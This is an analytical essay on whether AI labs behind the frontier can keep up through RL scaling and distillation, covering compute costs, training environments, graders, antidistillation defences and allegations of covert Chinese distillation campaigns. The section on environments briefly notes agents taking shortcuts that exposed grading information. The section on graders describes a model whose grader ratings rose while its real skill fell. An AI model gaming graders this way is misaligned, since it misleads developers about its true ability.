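The most rapid increase in RL compute can happen only once. After that, RL is an ordinary part of the training budget, and a follower whose compute stays a constant fraction of the leader's should fall no further behind.

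Ord explains in *How Well Does RL Scale?* why the early increases in RL were so cheap. If RL starts at 1 per cent of the cost of pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by only 9 per cent. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 82 per cent, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord also argues that each increase in RL training brings little improvement. On OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in RL raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while letting the model write 100 times as much when answering raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. Going from 20 to 80 per cent through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase, so a tenfold increase in RL is worth about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. In October 2025, Ord concluded that cheap RL scaling would probably end after one more tenfold increase.

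Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the charts contain few points. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the total cost. On comparable tests, Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as the method DeepSeek used for R1. Ord also suggests more broadly that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. The jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026 is evidence against this, though larger base models could explain part of the jump.

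If Ord is even roughly right, the poor returns on RL compute help followers. A follower with a tenth of the leader's RL compute could make up the difference by letting its model write about three times as much. Kimi K3, with its longer reasoning, fits this description. Followers also benefit from starting with little RL. If a developer's RL costs 5.5 per cent as much as pretraining, as R1's did, multiplying it by ten raises the total training cost by only 47 per cent. Followers could therefore still scale up RL cheaply when xAI no longer could.

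Epoch points out that more RL also lets models complete tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference, including many long software tasks. A follower with less RL training therefore cannot match those capabilities by generating more tokens.

### Costs that a finished model does not reveal

The $294,000 figure for R1 covers little besides the training runs. A lab trying to match another lab's model also needs tasks for its own model to practise on, graders to score the attempts, and enough experiments to find out what works. It cannot get these just by studying the finished model.

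An environment is a practice task together with the software in which the model attempts it. For a coding agent, this might be a faulty program and a set of tests that the repaired version has to pass. Environments take care to build properly. The LEGO-RL developers found agents taking shortcuts that exposed the grading information, and broken environments in which the reward did not depend on what the agent did. They had to hide each program's history while the agent worked and restrict the agent's network access. DeepSeek had too few environments of this kind for R1, which scored 53 per cent on the Aider coding test, compared with 62 per cent for o1. xAI reported a "massive data collection effort" to extend Grok 4's training beyond mathematics and coding.

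Environments are getting cheaper because developers can generate them automatically. DeepSeek made 1,827 this way for V3.2, according to Kambimbi's *DeepSeek V3.2*. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes another 2,200 training environments, generated from mechanisms with known solutions so that each task comes with its answer. Training used up nearly all of them in 34 steps, so a long run would need a very large supply. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find or generate enough varied problems. Automatic generation solves this only if the model learns something new from the added tasks.

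The cost of grading depends on the subject. Checking a mathematics answer costs almost nothing. For work with no single right answer, developers have usually collected large numbers of human ratings and trained a separate model to imitate them. Such a grader is expensive, and a model trained against it can earn higher ratings without improving. When DeepSeek trained a model using a grader that rated helpfulness, the ratings kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. For V4, DeepSeek replaced these graders with V4 itself, which grades attempts against written criteria and improves at grading through RL. This needed only a small number of human ratings.

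Experiments remain expensive for whoever runs them first. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used less than a quarter of their compute, and much of the rest went to comparing methods. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to predict a long run's outcome from a short one, which let developers abandon bad ideas earlier. Followers save even more when someone publishes the results. Little is known about how much leaders spend on experiments, and Epoch AI cautions that it could be far more than the cost of the final run.

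Data from real users is the main input that is not getting cheaper. A company with many business customers can see where its agents fail and build training tasks from those failures. Followers cannot generate that evidence automatically. Those that release open weights also lose some of it, because many customers run the models through other companies. Fireworks, one of those companies, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

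### Running the model at scale

A follower can match a leader's model and still be unable to run enough copies of it. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the solution OpenAI published in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The run amounted to about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method.

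A follower with an equally capable model but only enough capacity to run 1,000 agents would need 37 days to do the same work, or about 110 days if its model needed three times as many tokens. This assumes that the work divides evenly among the agents, which it probably doesn't. Even so, the shortage of capacity could add a delay nearly as long as the lag in capability.

This obstacle is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. It grew faster than computing power because newer chips are much better at running agents. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's capacity would need 18 months to run as many agents as the leader can today. But Epoch expects growth to slow, and Chinese followers may miss much of it because export controls keep the newest American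 chips from them.

More efficient software shortens the wait. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2 reached about the same score that December with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Some of this apparent saving may come from small models that do better on benchmarks than in real work.

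Companies such as Fireworks can run an open-weight model for customers, but the developer's research still depends on its own chips. RL needs enough chips generating attempts to keep the training chips busy, so a shortage of inference capacity also limits how much RL a developer can do. DeepSeek reduced this burden for V4 by storing many of the weights in a compact 4-bit form during generation. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) ran RL on the smaller V4-Flash with 128 Huawei chips and tested whether reusing old attempts could reduce the number of new ones needed. The experiment shows that RL can run on Chinese chips, but it used only 557 questions, so it doesn't show that RL can run on them at the scale of Grok 4.

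### How the forecast has fared

Amodei was right that the leading companies would spend far more on RL. If the estimate for Grok 4 is correct, xAI's RL spending reached hundreds of millions of dollars within six months of his essay. Spending in the billions is plausible by now, since a quarter of Anthropic's estimated training budget for 2025 would be about $1 billion.

But 22 months later, several companies outside the leading group still make reasoning models that are good by current standards. On Epoch's index and CAISI's tests, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed the leading models by about five to eight months, compared with 4.3 months for R1. The gap has widened, but far less than "rapidly cease" implied.

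The heaviest spending on RL did not secure a lasting lead either. xAI claimed first place on several tests for Grok 4, but a year later the labs that were behind were trying to match models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta had a large stock of chips but lost ground after its Llama 4 models disappointed. In the summer of 2026, scaling01 found Google behind the best Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. These companies could all afford RL on a scale that DeepSeek apparently could not.

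Keeping up with the frontier has become more expensive, but by much less than leading it. The minimum estimates for DeepSeek's RL costs rise about fivefold between R1 and V4 Pro, compared with a nearly 700-fold difference between R1 and Grok 4. Poor returns on the leaders' last few hundred million dollars, published recipes, and training on the leaders' outputs could each help explain how followers stayed close, but the public figures are too sparse to show how much each contributed. If followers do fall behind, the cost of larger base models and the shortage of chips to run agents are likelier causes than the cost of RL alone.

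## How distillation copies reasoning

Distillation lets a follower skip much of the trial and error of RL, because its own model (the student) learns from solutions written by another model (the teacher).

### The basic procedure

The developer first chooses problems, which should be too hard for the student to solve already and preferably have checkable answers. Alibaba dropped questions that were hard to verify, or that an older model could answer without working through them, from the first stage of reasoning training for its Qwen3 models, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that difficult problems needing long reasoning and a variety of strategies made the best training examples.

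The teacher then attempts each problem, often several times, and the developer saves the reasoning traces and answers. Many of these solutions are bad. Alibaba threw out those that had wrong final answers, were repetitive, seemed to be guesswork, switched language or reached a conclusion that didn't match the reasoning.

In the last step, the developer fine-tunes the student, which means continuing the training of an already pretrained model on a small set of chosen texts. If *x* is the problem and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens the teacher wrote, training minimises

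loss = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the problem and the teacher's output so far. A token assigned a probability of 10 per cent adds 2.3 to the loss, and one assigned 50 per cent adds 0.7. Pretraining uses the same calculation. The student generates no text while training on the teacher's output, so the developer avoids the slow token-by-token generation that takes up most of the chip time in RL.

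### The teacher as corrector or grader

A student trained this way learns only from the teacher's text. When it generates text on its own, it makes mistakes the teacher would not have made, and then has to continue from text unlike anything in its training. The problem is worse on long tasks, where there are more chances to make mistakes.

On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the attempt. ("Policy" is the RL term for the model in training, and the basic procedure is called off-policy because the text comes from elsewhere.) At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher calculates how probable it finds each possible next token *v*. Training then minimises

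loss = Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₛ(*v*) × ln(*p*ₛ(*v*) / *p*ₜₑₐ(*v*))

where *p*ₛ is the student's probability and *p*ₜₑₐ the teacher's. The inner sum, known as the reverse KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the student gives 90 per cent to one that starts a wrong step while the teacher gives it 1 per cent. That point in the attempt adds 3.8 to the loss, so training corrects the student most strongly where it went wrong.

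Swapping the two models in the formula gives the forward KL divergence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) explains that the forward version penalises a student for missing any approach the teacher might take, while the reverse version penalises it for writing text the teacher is unlikely to produce. The reverse version suits a small student that can't reproduce everything a large teacher does.

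Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts this with RL, where a wrong answer shows that an attempt failed but not where. The disadvantage of on-policy distillation is that the developer needs the teacher's probabilities. Anyone can calculate these for an open-weight model, but companies with closed models have a reason to hide them. According to *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), a survey of the research, Microsoft researchers have made a version work using only the teacher's text. Fu, Huang and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as increasingly common and list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using it.

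The teacher can also act as the grader in the student's own RL. The student writes an attempt *y*, the teacher scores it against written criteria, and training maximises the average score:

objective = average of *r*(*x*, *y*) over the student's attempts

The rest works as it did for R1-Zero, except that the teacher's score *r* replaces the check for a correct answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that used its model Claude this way. Using the teacher as a grader means the follower doesn't have to build one for work that has no single right answer. The follower still needs the computing for RL, because the student has to write every attempt. The teacher would also have to do about 5.3 million gradings for a run as long as R1-Zero's.

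### The negative result of 2023

Early attempts to copy a leading model looked more successful than they were. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups trained small open models on its answers and reported that these models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own copies, using base models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, most of it conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

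About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 per cent of the best copy's answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the copies did no better than their base models, and adding more data didn't help.

The copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13 per cent of the time, and the copy trained on the most data did so 81 per cent of the time. That copy's answers were nearly always confident and well organised, so crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss its errors.

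A second experiment had a more positive result. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions and answers similar to those in the Natural Questions test, and trained copies on these instead. The table gives scores on that test, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
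| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Targeted imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT, while broad imitation made that model worse. Larger base models did better throughout. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with a better base model had little to fear from imitators, and that open developers should improve their base models instead of copying.

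### Why copying worked in 2025

Less than two years later, DeepSeek compared distillation directly with RL. Both of its students started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters. One went through more than 10,000 steps of RL. DeepSeek fine-tuned the other on 800,000 examples generated with R1 and gave it no RL at all. These are the scores in *DeepSeek-R1*, in per cent:

| Test | RL alone | Distilled from R1 |
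|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, so the distilled model came fairly close to a teacher about twenty times its size. Preparing the fine-tuning data made up only $10,000 of the $294,000 cost that DeepSeek reported for R1.

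The RL result depends on one early recipe, and RL alone has done better elsewhere. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* cites a score of 73.6 per cent on AIME 2024 for Magistral, which the French company Mistral trained by RL without distillation, though from a different base model. DeepSeek also found that smaller models gained little from RL alone, so distillation's advantage over RL may be largest for small student models.

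Some student models needed very few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model answer them. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about $14 of computing at $2 per chip-hour.

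The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent. It reached 56.7 per cent when the researchers added the word "Wait" to its reasoning to keep it from finishing too early. The Gemini teacher scored 60 per cent. Choosing the examples carefully mattered, since training on 1,000 random ones gave only 36.7 per cent. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3 per cent but took more than 50 times as much computing. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the smaller differences mean little.

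Only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the student can't have been learning mainly from the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to reason during pretraining and that the examples merely activated this ability.

Three differences help explain why the results of 2025 look so different from those of 2023. First, ChatGPT's answers contained little of the working behind them, whereas R1's traces include false starts, checks and corrections that a student can learn to imitate. Second, the base models had become much stronger. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already scored 84 per cent on MATH-500 before training on Gemini traces. Third, the later experiments trained and tested students on similar problems, as Gudibande and colleagues had done in their successful second experiment.

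The newer results overturn the practical conclusion that Gudibande and colleagues drew in 2023 but fit much of their reasoning. They thought fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining. A few thousand examples can't supply all the facts that a weak base model lacks, but they can show a strong one how to work through a problem. No experiment has changed the traces, the base model and the choice of tests one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the newer results.

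### Learning from corrections

To measure how much on-policy distillation adds, Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a teacher's text and continued training it with either RL or on-policy distillation. The comparison covered only mathematics and coding questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Further chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
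| Followed by RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced a better model than RL with a tenth of the computing, not counting the computing used to train the teacher. Alibaba says it also widened the range of problems the student could solve. With 64 attempts at each problem, the student solved 90 per cent of AIME 2024 both before and after RL, and 93.3 per cent after on-policy distillation, a difference of only one problem.

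*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher has capabilities that the student has not already encountered in training. A developer trying to catch up may therefore gain less from distilling the highest-scoring model available than from distilling a weaker one that reasons more like its student.

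### Copying agents

Agents give the student more to copy, because a record of an agent's work includes its actions and their results as well as its reasoning. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student on a teacher's work with websites and varied how much of the teacher's reasoning the student saw. The student completed 41.5 per cent of the tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, when it saw all of the reasoning, and 33.6 per cent when it saw only the actions. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning traces matter, and that a follower can still copy a lot without them.

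Training the student on shortened reasoning traces worked worse than training it on none. When the researchers cut each block of reasoning to 500 characters, the success rate fell to 31 per cent, and at 250 characters it fell to 26.8 per cent. They suggest that the student learned to stop mid-thought.

Summaries can still be useful if they are complete. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) trained students on an agent's actions with short summaries in place of its full reasoning. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 21.7 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix bugs in real programs, but only 5.1 per cent when it could not reason before acting. A smaller student, trained on summaries shuffled so that each described a different step, did slightly worse on SWE-bench than one trained on actions alone (3.7 per cent against 5.5), so the content of the summaries mattered, not just their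 presence.

### What a large copying effort costs

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it attributed to three Chinese developers. Suppose that each exchange produced 5,000 tokens and that output cost $15 per million tokens:

16 million × 5,000 = 80 billion tokens

80,000 million-token units × $15 = $1.2 million

The length and the price are both assumptions. R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens on a set of contest problems, and responses of that length would raise the bill to $2.1 million, but many steps in an agent's work are much shorter. The 80 billion tokens would cost $4.8 million at o1's original price of $60 per million, and about $175,000 at R1's price of $2.19. These figures exclude the text sent to the teacher and the work of choosing problems.

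Training the student adds little to the cost. DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so one pass through 80 billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²² operations. At the price DeepSeek paid per operation for V3, that would cost about $40,000. Even with several passes, the total stays far below the roughly $200 million that xAI may have spent on Grok 4's RL.

Distillation costs this little because someone else has already paid to train the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation beats ordinary pretraining if a teacher already exists or will serve many students, up to a computing budget that grows with the size of the student. A developer that would have to train a teacher just to produce one student should train the student directly. Followers, by definition, already have a stronger model to learn from, which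 the leader lacks.

### What the student doesn't get

Distilling reasoning saves a follower most of the cost of RL but none of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek's distilled models show how much the base model matters. DeepSeek trained students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same 800,000 examples, and they scored 28.9, 55.5, 69.7 and 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024. A follower can download an open-weight base model, but if leaders' advantage comes increasingly from larger base models, training on their traces will recover less of it.

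The student also learns mainly what the follower asked about. In the 2023 experiment, training on tens of thousands of general conversations did not improve the student's answers to factual questions, while training on 6,000 relevant examples improved them a great deal. To match a leader across hundreds of kinds of work, a follower needs examples of each, and it can't request examples of an ability it hasn't noticed.

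A distilled model that does well in mathematics may still lack other skills that a model of its size can have. Alibaba's report compares the 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with Meta's own assistant of the same size, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. DeepSeek's version scored far higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics test (50.4 per cent against 6.3), but lower on tests of using software tools (21.5 against 49.6) and following precise instructions (59 against 75). DeepSeek had started from Meta's base model, not the finished assistant, so its version may never have acquired these skills, rather than lost them during distillation.

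Some evidence suggests that copied skills are also more fragile. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* describes a 2025 experiment in which fine-tuning on examples reduced performance on unfamiliar versions of a task by as much as 79.5 per cent, whereas RL improved it by 3.5 to 11 per cent. The experiment compared the two training methods in general, so it is weaker evidence about students trained on long reasoning traces. The survey also cites a distilled version of R1 that scored 14.7 per cent lower than an ordinary Qwen model on medical tasks. If this pattern holds for large models, it would help explain why followers look closer to the frontier on familiar tests than on private ones.

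### Whether the student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues expected the teacher's ability to be roughly the upper limit for a student model trained to imitate it. Training only on the teacher's text gives the student no signal that a different solution would have been better. RL removes this limit because it rewards any solution that works, including ones the teacher would never have written.

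Distillation also makes RL cheaper to start. By Ord's measure of information, a student model whose success rate has risen from 1 per cent to 50 per cent through distillation can learn up to 12 times as much from each attempt.

Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, followed this route. It first learned from traces by QwQ-32B, an older and much smaller Alibaba model. Then 170 steps of RL raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent. On a Spanish translation of the same contest, the finished model scored 86.7 per cent and QwQ-32B scored 76.7. The gap is only three problems, but the finished model also had the higher average across six tests in Spanish.

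So a student can surpass its teacher, at least when it has the stronger base model. The smaller Qwen3 student did not. RL raised its score from 55 to 67.6 per cent, while the larger Qwen3 models scored between 81 and 85. A follower with a weaker base model than the leader's is more like this smaller student. Imitation also stops saving the follower money once it catches up with the model it copied, because every further gain has to come from RL at full cost. By then the leader will usually have a better model.

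### Hiding the reasoning

Leading AI companies can make their models harder to copy by showing less of the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic give customers only a summary, and Claude's is about a fifth as long as the full trace, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Summaries can also be less useful to ordinary users. One summary in that study covered only how to format the answer and left out the mathematics, so a customer could not have used it to check the result.

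The web-agent experiment suggests how much summarising might hurt a student. When the teacher was given a larger thinking budget, its visible reasoning got no longer, and the student's success rate was 24.4 per cent instead of 41.5. The researchers suspect that the teacher did more hidden reasoning and showed a more condensed version of it. But the larger budget changed the teacher's behaviour as well as the text, so condensing may not have caused the whole drop.

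Hiding reasoning traces doesn't fully prevent copying, because followers can still see the final answers and actions and try to reconstruct the missing steps. *TraceForge* (2026) cites earlier work in which artificial traces gave better results than answers alone and, in some settings, than the original traces, though they did less well on coding.

### Altering the text

Another approach is to leave the reasoning visible but make it bad training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher picks each token *v*:

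probability of *v* ∝ *p*ₜₑₐ(*v*)^(1/τ) × e^(λΔ(*v*))

The first factor is the usual one, and τ sets how random the choice is. In the second, Δ estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and λ sets how much weight the estimate gets. When λ is zero, the teacher writes normally. Since the company doesn't know which student will learn from the text, it calculates Δ using a small stand-in model and a copy of it made slightly worse at the task. Δ is higher for tokens that the worse copy is more likely to produce than the original stand-in is.

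Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different family than the stand-in. When the teacher still answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly, students trained on its traces did worse than students not trained on them. Simply making the teacher's writing more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

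That is an impressive difference, but customers would still get a less accurate model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports roughly a 40 per cent loss in the student's accuracy for a 20 per cent loss in the teacher's on school-level arithmetic problems. Few companies could sell a reasoning model that much less reliable. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also found traces that mixed languages or contained meaningless fragments, sometimes with a correct answer at the end. It proposes a version of the defence that produces cleaner text.

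*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method that rewrites each trace after the teacher model has finished, so the answer doesn't change. Human judges agreed that the rewritten traces kept the original information, yet student models with up to 32 billion parameters learned less from them. This seems to be a better tradeoff for customers.

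No published work tests these defences against a realistic opponent. In experiments with very small models, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such defences stop working once the student undergoes its own RL, which any serious follower would do anyway. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards of this general kind, designed not to make Claude worse for legitimate customers, but it has not published how well they work.

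### Teachers that nobody can withdraw

All of these measures depend on the company controlling access to the teacher. Nobody controls access to R1, because anyone can keep a copy. Anyone running it can see its full traces and the probabilities needed for on-policy distillation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that, after publishing *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced their Gemini traces with ones from R1. The share of correct solutions in their 1,000 examples rose from 53.6 to 63 per cent.

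If every closed model became impossible to copy, most followers could still learn from the best open-weight model instead of going back to RL from scratch. Most estimates put that model three to eight months behind the frontier. A company like Moonshot would lose more, because its own models are already among the best open-weight ones and it would have no stronger model to learn from.

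## What followers took by distillation, and whether it can be stopped

American companies and officials have accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. The accusations give a fair idea of how much text the developers collected. It is harder to establish how much that text improved their models, because only the developers know what they trained on.

### The allegations

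In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. In June it accused Alibaba of doing the same with almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The think tank SCSP presents the figures from both accusations together in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026).

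| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests were for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents' reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

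Other American companies made similar complaints that February. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and get around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to distill Gemini.

American officials have gone further than the companies. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), in which they added StepFun and Z.ai to the four developers that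 Anthropic had named and called distillation the "core" of all six companies' development strategy.

Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of them came out after R1. Claude 3.7 was released a month after R1, and GPT-5 in August 2025, after the period the agencies give. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the list doesn't explain how DeepSeek got so close to o1 in January 2025.

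The advisory is also only partly independent of Anthropic's evidence. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it repeats the account of MiniMax's 24-hour switch. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies infer that the Chinese government was aware of the campaigns but offer no direct evidence.

In an article that AsiaOne carried in November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents from Chinese organisations. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for industry, but they don't tell companies to distil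 American models.

These documents show that distillation is routine in China and that researchers discuss it openly. But most of the examples involve small or specialised models, so they reveal little about how Moonshot or DeepSeek trained their best models.

### The replies

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the accusation about Kimi K3 by denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026). PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington had called similar claims in April "pure slander".

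Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, an American official told Reuters. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter, and that none of the six companies named in the security agencies' advisory commented on it.

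The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic distils its own models to make cheaper ones, and American developers of open-weight models also learn from other companies' outputs. Anthropic objects to the use of false accounts to obtain those outputs and train a competitor. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the American government makes much the same distinction, treating small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, and covert, industrial-scale distillation as theft.

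### Was there enough data to matter?

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks this is enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to about 20 billion tokens.

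On the same assumptions, DeepSeek collected only about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on V4 and suspected that a small team had been experimenting.

But a low count doesn't prove a small effect. Muennighoff and colleagues got large gains in mathematics from just 1,000 well-chosen examples, although their student was much weaker than the models DeepSeek was building by 2026. Anthropic could also count only the requests to Claude that it detected. Its count is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't rely heavily on Claude, but much weaker evidence that it didn't rely on OpenAI's models.

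R1-Zero is better evidence that DeepSeek could manage without a teacher, since it nearly matched R1 in mathematics after RL alone. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues from this that traces mostly give a model a convenient start, and that the big gains come later, when the model learns from its own attempts. The obstacles at that stage are faulty graders and a shortage of varied environments.

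Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, also points out that American labs pay human experts to write out their reasoning. Chinese developers could do the same, but Beren thinks they use American models mainly because that is much cheaper. If so, followers who lost access to those models could still develop the same abilities, but at a higher cost.

R1-Zero succeeded in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Its success is less informative about agents, the main target of the larger distillation campaigns. Anthropic also says developers use these campaigns to generate tens of thousands of tasks for RL, as well as answers to copy. Those tasks help with the shortage Beren considers most important.

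In a later article, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert suggests that copying helps most when a developer enters a new field. For example, American labs are far ahead on CritPt, a physics benchmark. A follower could collect a set of problems, get a frontier model's solutions and fine-tune on them, but it would still have much to do, including filtering more data and running extensive RL. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, because its text can be hard to fit into the student's other training. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as RL contributes more of the final performance.

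### Does the timing fit?

If distillation were the main reason Chinese models have caught up, we would expect the gap to shrink as the campaigns grew. SCSP gives rough figures for the gap on Epoch's capability index:

| Date | American lead, in ECI points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| July 2026 (Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 |

The gap narrowed mostly before January 2025, while the agencies date the organised distillation campaigns from late 2024. It then widened for most of a year in which, according to the agencies, all the main Chinese developers were distilling. It narrowed again in 2026, when the campaigns were at their largest, but Kimi K3 also had nearly three times as many parameters as Moonshot's previous generation of models. This timing is evidence against the strongest claims about distillation's effect, but it is consistent with a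 moderate effect, since the gap might have been wider throughout without distillation.

Most of the requests Anthropic describes concerned coding and agents, the areas where Chinese models have come closest to American ones. This is consistent with distillation having helped them catch up. But customers pay for these skills, and code is easy to check automatically, so developers would have worked hardest on them with or without Claude's help.

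The lag formula gives a rough upper limit on how much distillation helps followers. A follower with 7 per cent of the leader's compute should be thirteen months behind, but the measured lag is four to eight months. If distillation accounted for the whole difference, ending it would push followers back by five to nine months.

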